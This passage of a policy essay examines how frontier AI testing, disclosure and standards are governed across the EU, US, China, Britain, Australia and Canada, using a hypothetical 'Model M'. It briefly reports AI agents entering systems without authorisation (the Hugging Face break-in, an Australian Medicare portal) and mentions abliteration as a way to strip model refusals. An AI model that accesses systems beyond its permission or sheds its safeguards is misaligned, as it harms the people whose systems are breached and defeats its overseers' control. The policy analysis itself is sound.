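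Copyright is another obstacle. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that it is unclear whether the EU could give free access to a specification based on ISO/IEC texts. The Commission might have to either leave out international standards, making European rules differ more from everyone else's, or reproduce them without payment and face lawsuits.

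The Commission cannot yet write common specifications for Model M's own duties. Article 41 of the AI Act allows them only after the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one. The Commission has made no such request for general-purpose models.

The United States is trying to widen participation before a standards organisation starts work on a text. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it gathers ideas from anyone who wants to send them, writes a fairly complete preliminary text, and offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first topics included testing and the documentation of models and datasets. Academics who don't have time for years of committee meetings can influence the text by emailing their ideas to NIST.

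A zero draft is meant to speed up the writing, which is the slowest part of the work, whereas skipping a final vote saves a couple of months. But the committee can still rewrite everything, and the later votes take as long as before. A government agency that supplies the first draft also gains influence over what the committee discusses, and other countries may be wary of that if the agency is American. NIST's openness reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because NIST decides which suggestions to include.

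The methods could be combined. If the Commission requested a standard on testing general-purpose models in January 2027, and JTC 21 started from a good public draft, it might finish in less than the four years the Commission hopes will become the average. If it took four years, the standard would appear in January 2031. By then, Model M's developer would have released several newer models and tested all of them under the Code of Practice or by its own methods.

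## Deciding which requirements should be binding

Governments can make a requirement binding before the standard for it is finished. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, although no committee has yet agreed on how to do it. Other governments rely on developers' promises to run such evaluations.

The table is current as of December 5, 2026. "Binding" means a law requires the measure of at least some frontier developers. "Voluntary" means an official text or an agreement with companies calls for it. "Undrafted" means the government has neither adopted nor announced a text, even if individual legislators have introduced bills.

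| Requirement | EU | US states | US federal | China | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data summary | Binding | Binding in California | Undrafted | Undrafted for the public; regulators can demand details | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | Undrafted |
| Respect for opt-outs | Binding | Undrafted | Undrafted | Voluntary | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | Undrafted |
| Evaluation by the developer | Binding | Binding only where the developer's own framework promises it | Voluntary | Binding for services that can shape public opinion | Voluntary | Planned |
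| Government testing before release | The AI Office may test but need not | Undrafted | Voluntary | Registration binding for services that can shape public opinion | Voluntary | Undrafted |
| Published safety framework | Voluntary (summary only) | Binding in California; in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Planned |
| Outside audit | Voluntary, as outside evaluation | Binding in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary | Undrafted | Undrafted | Planned, as independent evaluation |
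| Incident report | Binding | Binding in California; in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary | Binding for illegal content | Voluntary | Planned |

China's binding requirements in the table come from its 2023 interim measures for generative AI, which apply to services that companies offer to the public and exempt research models. Providers must assess the safety of any service that can shape public opinion and register it with the authorities, in practice before launch. No other government in the table comes as close to approving models in advance. But the assessment mostly covers what a service tells its users, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking into hospital computer systems.

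Outside China, legislators have mostly required developers to disclose information. No government there requires any official approval before a release, and most of the debate in the autumn of 2026 was about whether one should.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now inspect models, impose fines, and restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

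On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. He read the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or complied with it by other means.

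The Commission confirmed the requests on September 1. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had neither joined voluntary talks with the office nor published a training data summary. A misleading answer can cost a provider as much as a missing data summary. For Model M's developer, that is up to $60 million, even if the model itself is harmless.

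On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

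A recall would work on Model M as long as it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could switch off access in Europe within hours. It would work badly on a model whose parameters anyone can download, since the provider can't delete other people's copies. Enforcement against companies that build high-risk products on top of models is also further behind. Gao reported that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for market surveillance.

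The American states' penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation in California and no more than $3 million in New York. Suppose Model M would bring in an extra $200 million a year. If its developer skipped the 20 business days of testing it promised in its framework, it could release the model four weeks earlier, which would be worth about $15 million.

A fine deters this if

p × F > G

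where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and G is the gain. With the EU's $60 million, p has to be above about 25 percent. With California's $1 million, the fine would not be enough even if the developer were certain to be caught, unless the state could count at least 15 separate violations.

The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost customers and other lawsuits, which may worry a developer more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access, and cite SB 53 to argue that it is not a sufficient defence that an agent acted on its own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A suit like this can be expensive, but it comes after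 the harm, and it can only succeed if somebody finds out what happened.

### The case for compulsory testing

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. The Dutch government published the text on September 22 as a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The list Finland's president had posted the day before had 20 countries.

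Most of these countries have no frontier developer of their own. An AI agent from a California company can break into a hospital's computers in Nairobi or Tallinn, and neither Kenya nor Estonia can inspect that company. If testing is optional, their safety depends on how careful a foreign company chooses to be. This seems to me a better reason for a common rule than any of the statement's general remarks about the pace of AI, and a country can accept it without taking a position on whether AI could escape human control.

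The signatories call on companies to adopt protocols that include mandatory testing but do not promise to pass laws themselves, so the wording is weaker than the headlines suggested. A bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Eight of the 20 countries on the Finnish list belong to the EU, which already requires evaluation. The other 12 could still keep untested models off their markets, and Model M's developer would not want to lose access to Canada and Australia.

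Britain, France and Japan did later sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated November 9, together with six other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration commits them to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment has no effect until an authority chooses a standard. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

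Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that the law should require government testing before release for the models that define the frontier, because their abilities may be new and their risks poorly understood, and because governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. For example, an official who has seen classified reports of attacks on power grids could write a test that Model M's developer could not. Microsoft also wants legislators to give governments powers in advance, ranging from requiring extra testing and safeguards to restricting computing power, so that governments don't have to improvise in a crisis.

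The practical difficulty is staffing. Suppose testing one model takes six people 20 business days, or 120 person-days. If everyone in the AI Office's 36-person unit worked 220 days a year and did nothing else, the unit could complete 66 tests a year. Ten developers each releasing a new version every month would need 120 tests a year. The office would then have to either delay harmless updates or let some updates through untested.

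Microsoft's narrower rule might mean 20 tests a year, which the EU could probably manage. The American centre would struggle, because 20 tests at $500,000 each would use up its entire $10 million budget. Microsoft says governments should invest more and build on the industry's existing methods, while keeping the authority to decide. Building on existing methods saves time, but officials who depend on a company's methods may find it harder to see what those methods miss.

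Australia has gone furthest towards a new law. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, and on November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory duties for frontier developers. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six duties: keep models secure, identify and manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and update practices as standards evolve. A new regulator would enforce them.

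The last duty is sensible because it lets the law keep up with testing methods without an amendment each time. The plan's weakness is that it is incomplete. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, but in November it had no bill text, no settled definition of which models the law would cover and no penalties. Australia is also a small market. If Model M's developer earned 2 percent of its revenue there, or $40 million, a separate Australian evaluation at $1 million would cost 2.5 percent of its Australian revenue. The developer might pay, or it might release its models later in Australia than elsewhere. Australia could avoid most of this problem by accepting an evaluation done for another country.

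### The case for voluntary standards

Britain's AI Security Institute wants to work out best practice with developers and has not asked for mandatory requirements. This approach helps with testing because engineers who don't fear a penalty are more likely to show the institute an unfinished model and admit what worries them about it. The institute can also revise its guidance within weeks when a test becomes too easy.

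But the institute sees only what companies choose to show it, and a developer in a hurry can decline testing, even though it may be the one that most needs it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, seems to want faster action than the institute does. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to push for international "guardrails", and has warned that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

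The Dumfries House Principles require even less of developers. They came from a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, published them on December 4. The ten principles state, among other things, that "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. It names people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants, whereas LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls several of the companies signatories.

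Thesis9 makes the best case for the principles, which is that critics can quote them later. Under one of the more specific passages, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, such as those in health or justice. If a company that welcomed the principles sold a system with no such appeal, journalists could point to the contradiction. The principle on prudence is much harder to use this way, because Model M's developer could release the model with a score of 66 percent on its intrusion exercises, or hold it back, and call either decision prudent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

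Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing before release and for incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

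The companies could start quickly, they have staff who know how to test frontier models, and they don't need Congress. OpenAI insists that the effort would complement binding federal rules, not replace them.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded by them. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, FINRA can expel a firm that breaks its rules, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. An AI developer expelled by the Standards Authority could keep selling its model. The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without that order, their body would write rules as FINRA does but lack FINRA's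 power to make firms obey them.

### The federal dispute in the United States

President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. At the end of September, his administration instead agreed with six companies on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which the companies' promises include hiring auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and LaCasse wrote in December that it was unknown what would happen to a company that missed its deadlines.

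House Speaker Mike Johnson justified not legislating by telling reporters that changes in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". On this view, if Congress had written those proposals into law, the country would now be bound by outdated rules. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the commitment a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

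The states have filled part of the gap, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A fair argument for a single national rule is that state requirements differ. Model M's developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and will soon have 72 hours in New York, and other states could set different deadlines. But overriding the states before Congress passes a law would leave American developers with no binding safety rules written for frontier models.

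OpenAI proposes the opposite order, in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress eventually turns them into national law. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's policy work, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants mandatory national requirements based on a model's capabilities, and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the company has supported. He acknowledges that the recent jump in what its models can do has led OpenAI to back some bills it had not endorsed before.

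A leading developer is asking for compulsory rules and the president is refusing them. This may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Bill Gates has already sent its members a plan that includes a separate AI regulator. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Rules that come too early

Johnson's objection is serious for a law about testing, because exercises written into a statute could become too easy long before Congress amended it.

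Legislators can avoid this by requiring tests for named dangers and leaving the methods to guidance that a regulator can revise. The EU has done roughly that, and Australia plans to. This approach makes violations harder to prove, because Model M's developer can defend almost any reasonable-looking test if the law requires only an appropriate one.

Disclosure rules stay useful much longer than testing rules. A duty to publish the number of exercises, the budget and the score works for any benchmark, including future ones. A badly designed disclosure rule also does less harm, because it produces a document that nobody reads, whereas a badly designed testing rule could hold back a harmless model or give official approval to a dangerous one.

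### Small and open-weight developers

Testing has a large fixed cost. If a full set of dangerous-capability tests costs $3 million, Model M's developer would spend 0.15 percent of its yearly revenue on them. A start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million would spend 15 percent, which could easily deter it from training such a model. A published framework and a data summary might cost $50,000 in staff time, or 0.25 percent of the start-up's revenue. The objection is therefore much stronger against testing than against disclosure.

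Lehane would limit the requirements to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers who are nowhere near it. This works for most small firms, but not for one that does build a frontier model. Exempting that firm would leave a dangerous model untested, while charging it the full cost of testing might bankrupt it. If the government ran the tests at public expense, the firm would avoid the cost but would still have to wait its turn.

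Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Many developers give these models away and earn little from them, so they can least afford expensive tests. Yet testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a danger afterwards can't withdraw them. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. The Paris Declaration asks developers to address abliteration without losing the benefits of open models for research.

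Lehane argues that safety rules shouldn't become a policy against open weights, and that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. If so, a rule based on capability wouldn't apply to most of them, even without a special exemption. An open model as capable as Model M would be a poor candidate for lighter testing.

### Incumbents and antitrust

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The Standards Authority's founders could, for instance, require a test that takes 50,000 chips to run, or certify only auditors who already work for them. The founders could adopt either rule in good faith, because engineers at large companies tend to regard what they already do as the minimum.

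Incumbents can also influence a government's tests, particularly if officials borrow the methods from industry. But a public regulator usually has to publish its rules and can be challenged in court. Incumbents have less to gain from influencing disclosure rules, since a start-up can fill in a form without anyone's approval. Large companies do benefit from keeping the form vague, but this harms the people who read the disclosures more than it harms competitors.

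Antitrust law creates a further risk for voluntary testing. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release any model until 20 days of tests were complete, customers would wait longer for new products because of a deal between competitors, and a court could ask whether safety was the real reason. A 2004 US law limits the damages that standards bodies face if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but it doesn't protect participating companies. Courts have often shielded securities regulators such as FINRA because the SEC supervises them, but the Standards Authority would have no such supervisor.

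If a statute required the same 20 days, there would be no agreement between competitors to challenge under antitrust law. A body that only published a common format for system cards would also run little antitrust risk, because each company would still decide for itself when to release. The risk comes mainly from joint decisions about releases and from excluding rivals.

### Promises under competition

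On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported him. The four run competing labs, and each could have slowed his own company but not the others.

A promise to test has the same problem. If Model M's developer and its main rival both wait four weeks, neither gains customers at the other's expense. But if only Model M's developer waits, its rival has four weeks to sign up customers who may never come back. Even a developer that wants to keep its word may cut the tests short because it expects its rival to do so. Duball recounts a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that executives pushed for faster testing.

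A law helps here by punishing companies that cheat and reassuring those that comply, but it only works for companies within its jurisdiction. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States could ignore the laws of both, and American developers would still face competitive pressure from it.

Competition also discourages voluntary disclosure, because a company that publishes its failures looks worse than one that doesn't. This problem is easier to fix for disclosure than for testing, because every company can publish on the same terms without delaying a release, and rivals can check the public documents for missing results.

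### What legislators could require now

People also object to mandatory disclosure, as xAI has in its complaints about trade secrets and compelled speech. Requiring a developer to run a test raises neither problem until somebody publishes the result. The EU gives the public only a summary, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

The objections about timing, cost and delay, by contrast, apply mainly to testing. Legislators who take them seriously still have good reason to require frameworks, test results and incident reports from developers, and several have done so. They could also require developers of the most capable models to test for named dangers and explain their methods, without setting a benchmark or pass mark in law.

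Compulsory government testing needs more preparation. It makes sense for a small number of models if the testers have enough staff and a deadline, so that slow testing can't block a release indefinitely. The law would also have to let an official delay a release until the developer had fixed a problem the tests found, and give the developer a quick way to appeal. If government testers found that a model could break into hospital networks with little help, publishing the finding instead would alert attackers as well as hospitals.

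## Having results accepted across borders

Suppose the American testing centre has tested Model M, and Canada's government must decide whether its public hospitals may use the model. Canada could repeat the tests, perhaps for $1 million and a month's delay. If 30 countries did the same, they would spend $30 million in total to learn roughly the same thing. Canada could instead rely on the American result, provided it has access to it.

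A country can accept a foreign test result without accepting the decision that followed it. Model M's score of 66 percent is below its developer's threshold of 70 for stronger safeguards, but Canada might set its own threshold at 60. Canada could then trust the American score and still demand safeguards that nobody in the United States had required. Canada would also need to know which version of the model the testers used, with which tools, and whether the hospitals would get the same version.

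Governments have several ways to rely on each other's work. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What it needs | Whether it exists for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A table matching two sets of requirements | Two written texts and someone to compare them | Only for general AI guidance |
| Shared test methods | Agreement on tasks, settings, scoring and reporting | Partly, as voluntary guidance on automated tests |
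| Acceptance of a foreign evaluator's report | Proof that the evaluator is competent and independent, and access to the full report | Case by case |
| A mutual recognition treaty | Comparable laws, and testers that both sides trust | No |
| One international body | Staff, money, access to models, and governments willing to act on its findings | No, only proposals |

In 2023, NIST and Singapore's technology regulator published a table that matches parts of NIST's risk management framework with parts of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, so a company can see which work it can reuse. But two requirements can cover the same subject and differ greatly in strictness. For example, a requirement to "test for severe risks" could mean a weekend of testing in one country and 20 business days in another.

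Shared methods reduce that problem. Joint tests by the network of government institutes showed that small differences in method could change a score. Even with a shared method, Canada still has to trust that the American testers followed it.

The EU comes closest to the third arrangement. Companies that signed its Code of Practice send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, and the evaluators can be foreign. The office can still disagree with them. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle between governments, because the American centre does some of its testing in classified settings and may be unable to send Canada the details. The British and American institutes avoided this problem with Kimi K3 by assessing the model together.

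A treaty goes further by obliging each side to accept the other's tests or certificates. The European Union and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered several kinds of product. Trust can be slow to build, however. For medicines, the two sides began relying on each other's factory inspections only in 2017, after revising that part of the treaty, and the American regulator finished assessing every member state's inspectors in 2019.

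Article 39 of the AI Act allows for such treaties. It lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems for the EU market if their country has an agreement with the EU. This could help the maker of a diagnosis tool built on Model M, but it doesn't cover Model M itself, because the Act has no certification procedure for general-purpose models.

The UN's aviation organisation, ICAO, sets minimum standards and audits how well countries supervise safety. It doesn't certify aircraft, although people often cite aviation as the example of a single international body. National authorities issue the certificates, and other countries must recognise them if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Even this system depends on continuing trust. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China, the EU and others grounded the plane in March 2019 before the United States did, and the European regulator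 later ran its own review before letting it fly again.

### The trade rule and its exceptions

Trade law already pushes governments towards common standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that makes a compulsory technical rule for products must base it on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished. A rule that follows these standards and serves one of the aims named in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

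A government may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The agreement lists aims such as national security, preventing deception, and protecting health and safety. The list is not exhaustive, so a government could argue that protecting fundamental rights is also a legitimate aim.

In 2002 Peru won a WTO case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species although an international food standard allowed it for others. The appeal judges ruled that Peru, as the complaining country, had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate. A country that challenged the EU's AI rules would likewise have to show that an ISO/IEC standard protected Europeans well enough.

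The agreement also requires governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even if the other country's procedures differ, as long as they are satisfied that the results give equivalent assurance. Canada would decide for itself whether the American result met that condition, so its duty is closer to considering the result than accepting it.

The rule currently has little force for Model M. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers reach through an online interface is probably a service, for which WTO rules on standards are weaker. A medical scanner with the model built in would count as a good. There are also hardly any international standards for frontier models. Guidance from the network of institutes probably doesn't qualify, because an international standard has to come from a body open to all WTO members, and the network has only ten members. Enforcement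 is weak too, because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing.

### Europe's separate standards

European and international committees can write a standard jointly, so that one text serves both. JTC 21, the European committee on AI, has shared some work with ISO/IEC, including the transparency taxonomy. But it decided not to jointly develop two of its most important standards, those on risk management and quality management.

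The ISO/IEC texts protect an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people. A bank could follow the ISO/IEC texts well, lose no money, and still treat rejected applicants unfairly.

This is a good argument for different requirements, and it fits the exception in trade law. But the decision creates extra work for companies. A Canadian toolmaker with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs more documents and procedures for Europe, and a European toolmaker that follows EN 18286 may still have to get the ISO/IEC certificate for customers elsewhere. A table matching the two standards' requirements could reduce the work for both. Europe could also propose its text to ISO/IEC later, but other countries would have little reason to adopt a standard built around an EU law unless they had passed a similar one.

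### Three choices of members

A smaller group can agree faster, but outsiders have less reason to accept the standards it agrees on. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups on responsiveness (how quickly they can write and revise standards), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
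|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten like-minded countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Everyone in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical compatibility |

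Like-minded countries have similar ideas about acceptable risk, so they could plausibly agree on a threshold for Model M's intrusion exercises. China might reject the threshold because it had no part in setting it. The paper expresses the hope that other countries would copy good standards anyway.

The second group would contain the countries that build nearly all frontier models, but most of the world would have no say. China might also be reluctant to join a group full of American allies, so the paper suggests China and the United States could start alone. Incident plans suit them because each benefits from knowing what the other would do in an emergency, even if they disagree about much else.

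SC 42 had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. Its weaknesses are speed and expertise, because committees typically revise standards every five years and SC 42's members are mostly general standards organisations. Under this model, the AI institutes would advise their national standards bodies and perhaps send experts to the working groups.

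Events since 2024 support the ranking on speed, but less strongly than the labels "high" and "low" suggest. The network of institutes took 20 months to finish its first guidance document, and SC 42's planned standard on testing generative AI is still a draft after about 18 months.

The paper recommends using the three groups together, which seems right. The institutes could agree on how to report a model's score and its uncertainty, try the method for a year, and then offer it to SC 42. If SC 42 adopted it, the method would gain wider acceptance and some support from trade law.

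The United States and China have discussed an arrangement similar to the one the paper suggests for them. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked about a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. The two countries could do this without trusting each other's tests, but they would have to agree on what counts as serious.

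### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has supported several versions of an international body. In May 2026 it favoured one led by the United States with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a standards-setting forum when G7 leaders met AI executives in France. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who was there, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies" (Hemmadi, 2026).

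Altman said in the Financial Times on July 1 that his US-led forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies enforcement as the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

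Access to the technology would give governments a reason to join, though a weaker one for countries that could download a nearly equivalent open-weight model. Access would also make governments dependent on whoever controlled it. The month before Altman's article, an American order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Canada might reasonably ask whether Washington could force the withdrawal of Model M after Canadian hospitals had come to rely on it.

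OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, is more modest. It proposes a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, standard-setting would run through the American centre and national industry bodies, and would build on the safety institutes of countries including Britain, Japan, Kenya and India.

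The standards could cover how much AI research happens without people, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to rank incidents by severity. OpenAI ruled out licences and compulsory review before release. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law.

Canada could use such standards to interpret Model M's American score, but the plan would not oblige it to accept the score. That makes the plan easier to agree on but limits what it can achieve. Having the United States lead is another weakness, because it still has no binding federal rules for frontier models, and Lehane wrote that it must establish credible standards at home if it is going to lead abroad.

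### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the board to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis.

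The comparison supports only part of the plan. The FSB coordinates financial regulators and reviews how well its members carry out agreed reforms. It can't bind them, and it doesn't examine a bank's new product before customers can buy it. A board that tested Model M would need engineers, secure computers and the developer's cooperation, which the FSB has never needed.

A body modelled more closely on the FSB might be more useful to Canada's hospitals. It could review whether the American, British and Japanese institutes test competently, stay independent of developers and share enough of their evidence. Canada could then rely on any institute that passed. The FSB's membership is also a helpful precedent because it includes both the United States and China.

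On December 3, Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). His public remarks leave open who would join the board, who would pay for it and whether it could stop a release. When a reporter asked him in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In Europe, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have asked EU leaders to back the idea, according to Uuk.

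### The UN and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue lets governments discuss it. Neither one tests models or approves tests done by others. They are most useful to governments with few experts of their own, which would otherwise get much of their information from AI companies.

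In September 2026 the Security Council heard from Altman and Bengio, and a group of countries including Canada issued a joint statement calling for stronger oversight of AI. At the time, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Because the United States has a veto, the Security Council is very unlikely to adopt binding rules while that remains the US position.

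In a letter to the G20 at the end of August (Financial Stability Board, 2026), the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier models. He warned that many countries lack effective procedures for managing release, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports.

Britain's G20 presidency has so far produced only the prime minister's stated intention to seek "guardrails". The European Commission is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials hope the American midterm elections have made such an agreement more likely.

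### China's position

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The document opposes exclusive groups and ideological divisions in AI, calls for a greater voice for developing countries, and supports discussing an international institution within the UN. It also calls for a testing system based on risk levels.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, favours writing standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC and sharing information about safety threats. When China presented the plan, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

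These documents favour opening membership to all states, which would give developing countries a real say. Open membership also suits China, which would be outnumbered in a group of American allies. American officials and companies are wary of some of the same forums. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* cites criticism that weak procedures at the ITU let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies left.

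Neither Chinese document sets up a procedure for one country to accept another's test results. Such a procedure would probably have to separate results by subject, because Chinese tests for public AI services cover political content as well as physical danger. Canada might use a Chinese finding about a model's hacking ability, but it would have no use for one about criticism of the Communist Party. China would not accept a Canadian safety test as proof that a model was fit for the Chinese public.

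In 2024, China had no direct counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to fill that role internationally, so the institutes at least have a Chinese body to talk to.

### Countries that cannot run their own tests

Most governments will never have a team that can test Model M. Many small countries have solved a similar problem with medicines by relying on a larger regulator's work while keeping the final decision. Under one World Health Organization procedure, a manufacturer lets participating countries see, in confidence, the full assessment of its drug, and those countries aim to decide whether to approve it within 90 days.

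Suppose Ghana wanted to do this for Model M. The developer would have to let the American centre share its full report, including the settings and the transcripts. Ghana could then run a spot check if it had access to the same version. Repeating 50 of the 200 exercises at $10 each would cost $500 in computing. A model that solves 66 percent of the exercises should succeed on roughly 26 to 40 of the 50. A result of 15 would show that something was wrong with the report or the version. A result of 30 would fit both 66 percent and 60 percent, so the check would catch only large errors.

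Ghana could also share the cost of an evaluation with other countries. If 20 countries paid $50,000 each, they could commission a $1 million evaluation and choose the evaluator themselves, which would make them less dependent on the United States or China.

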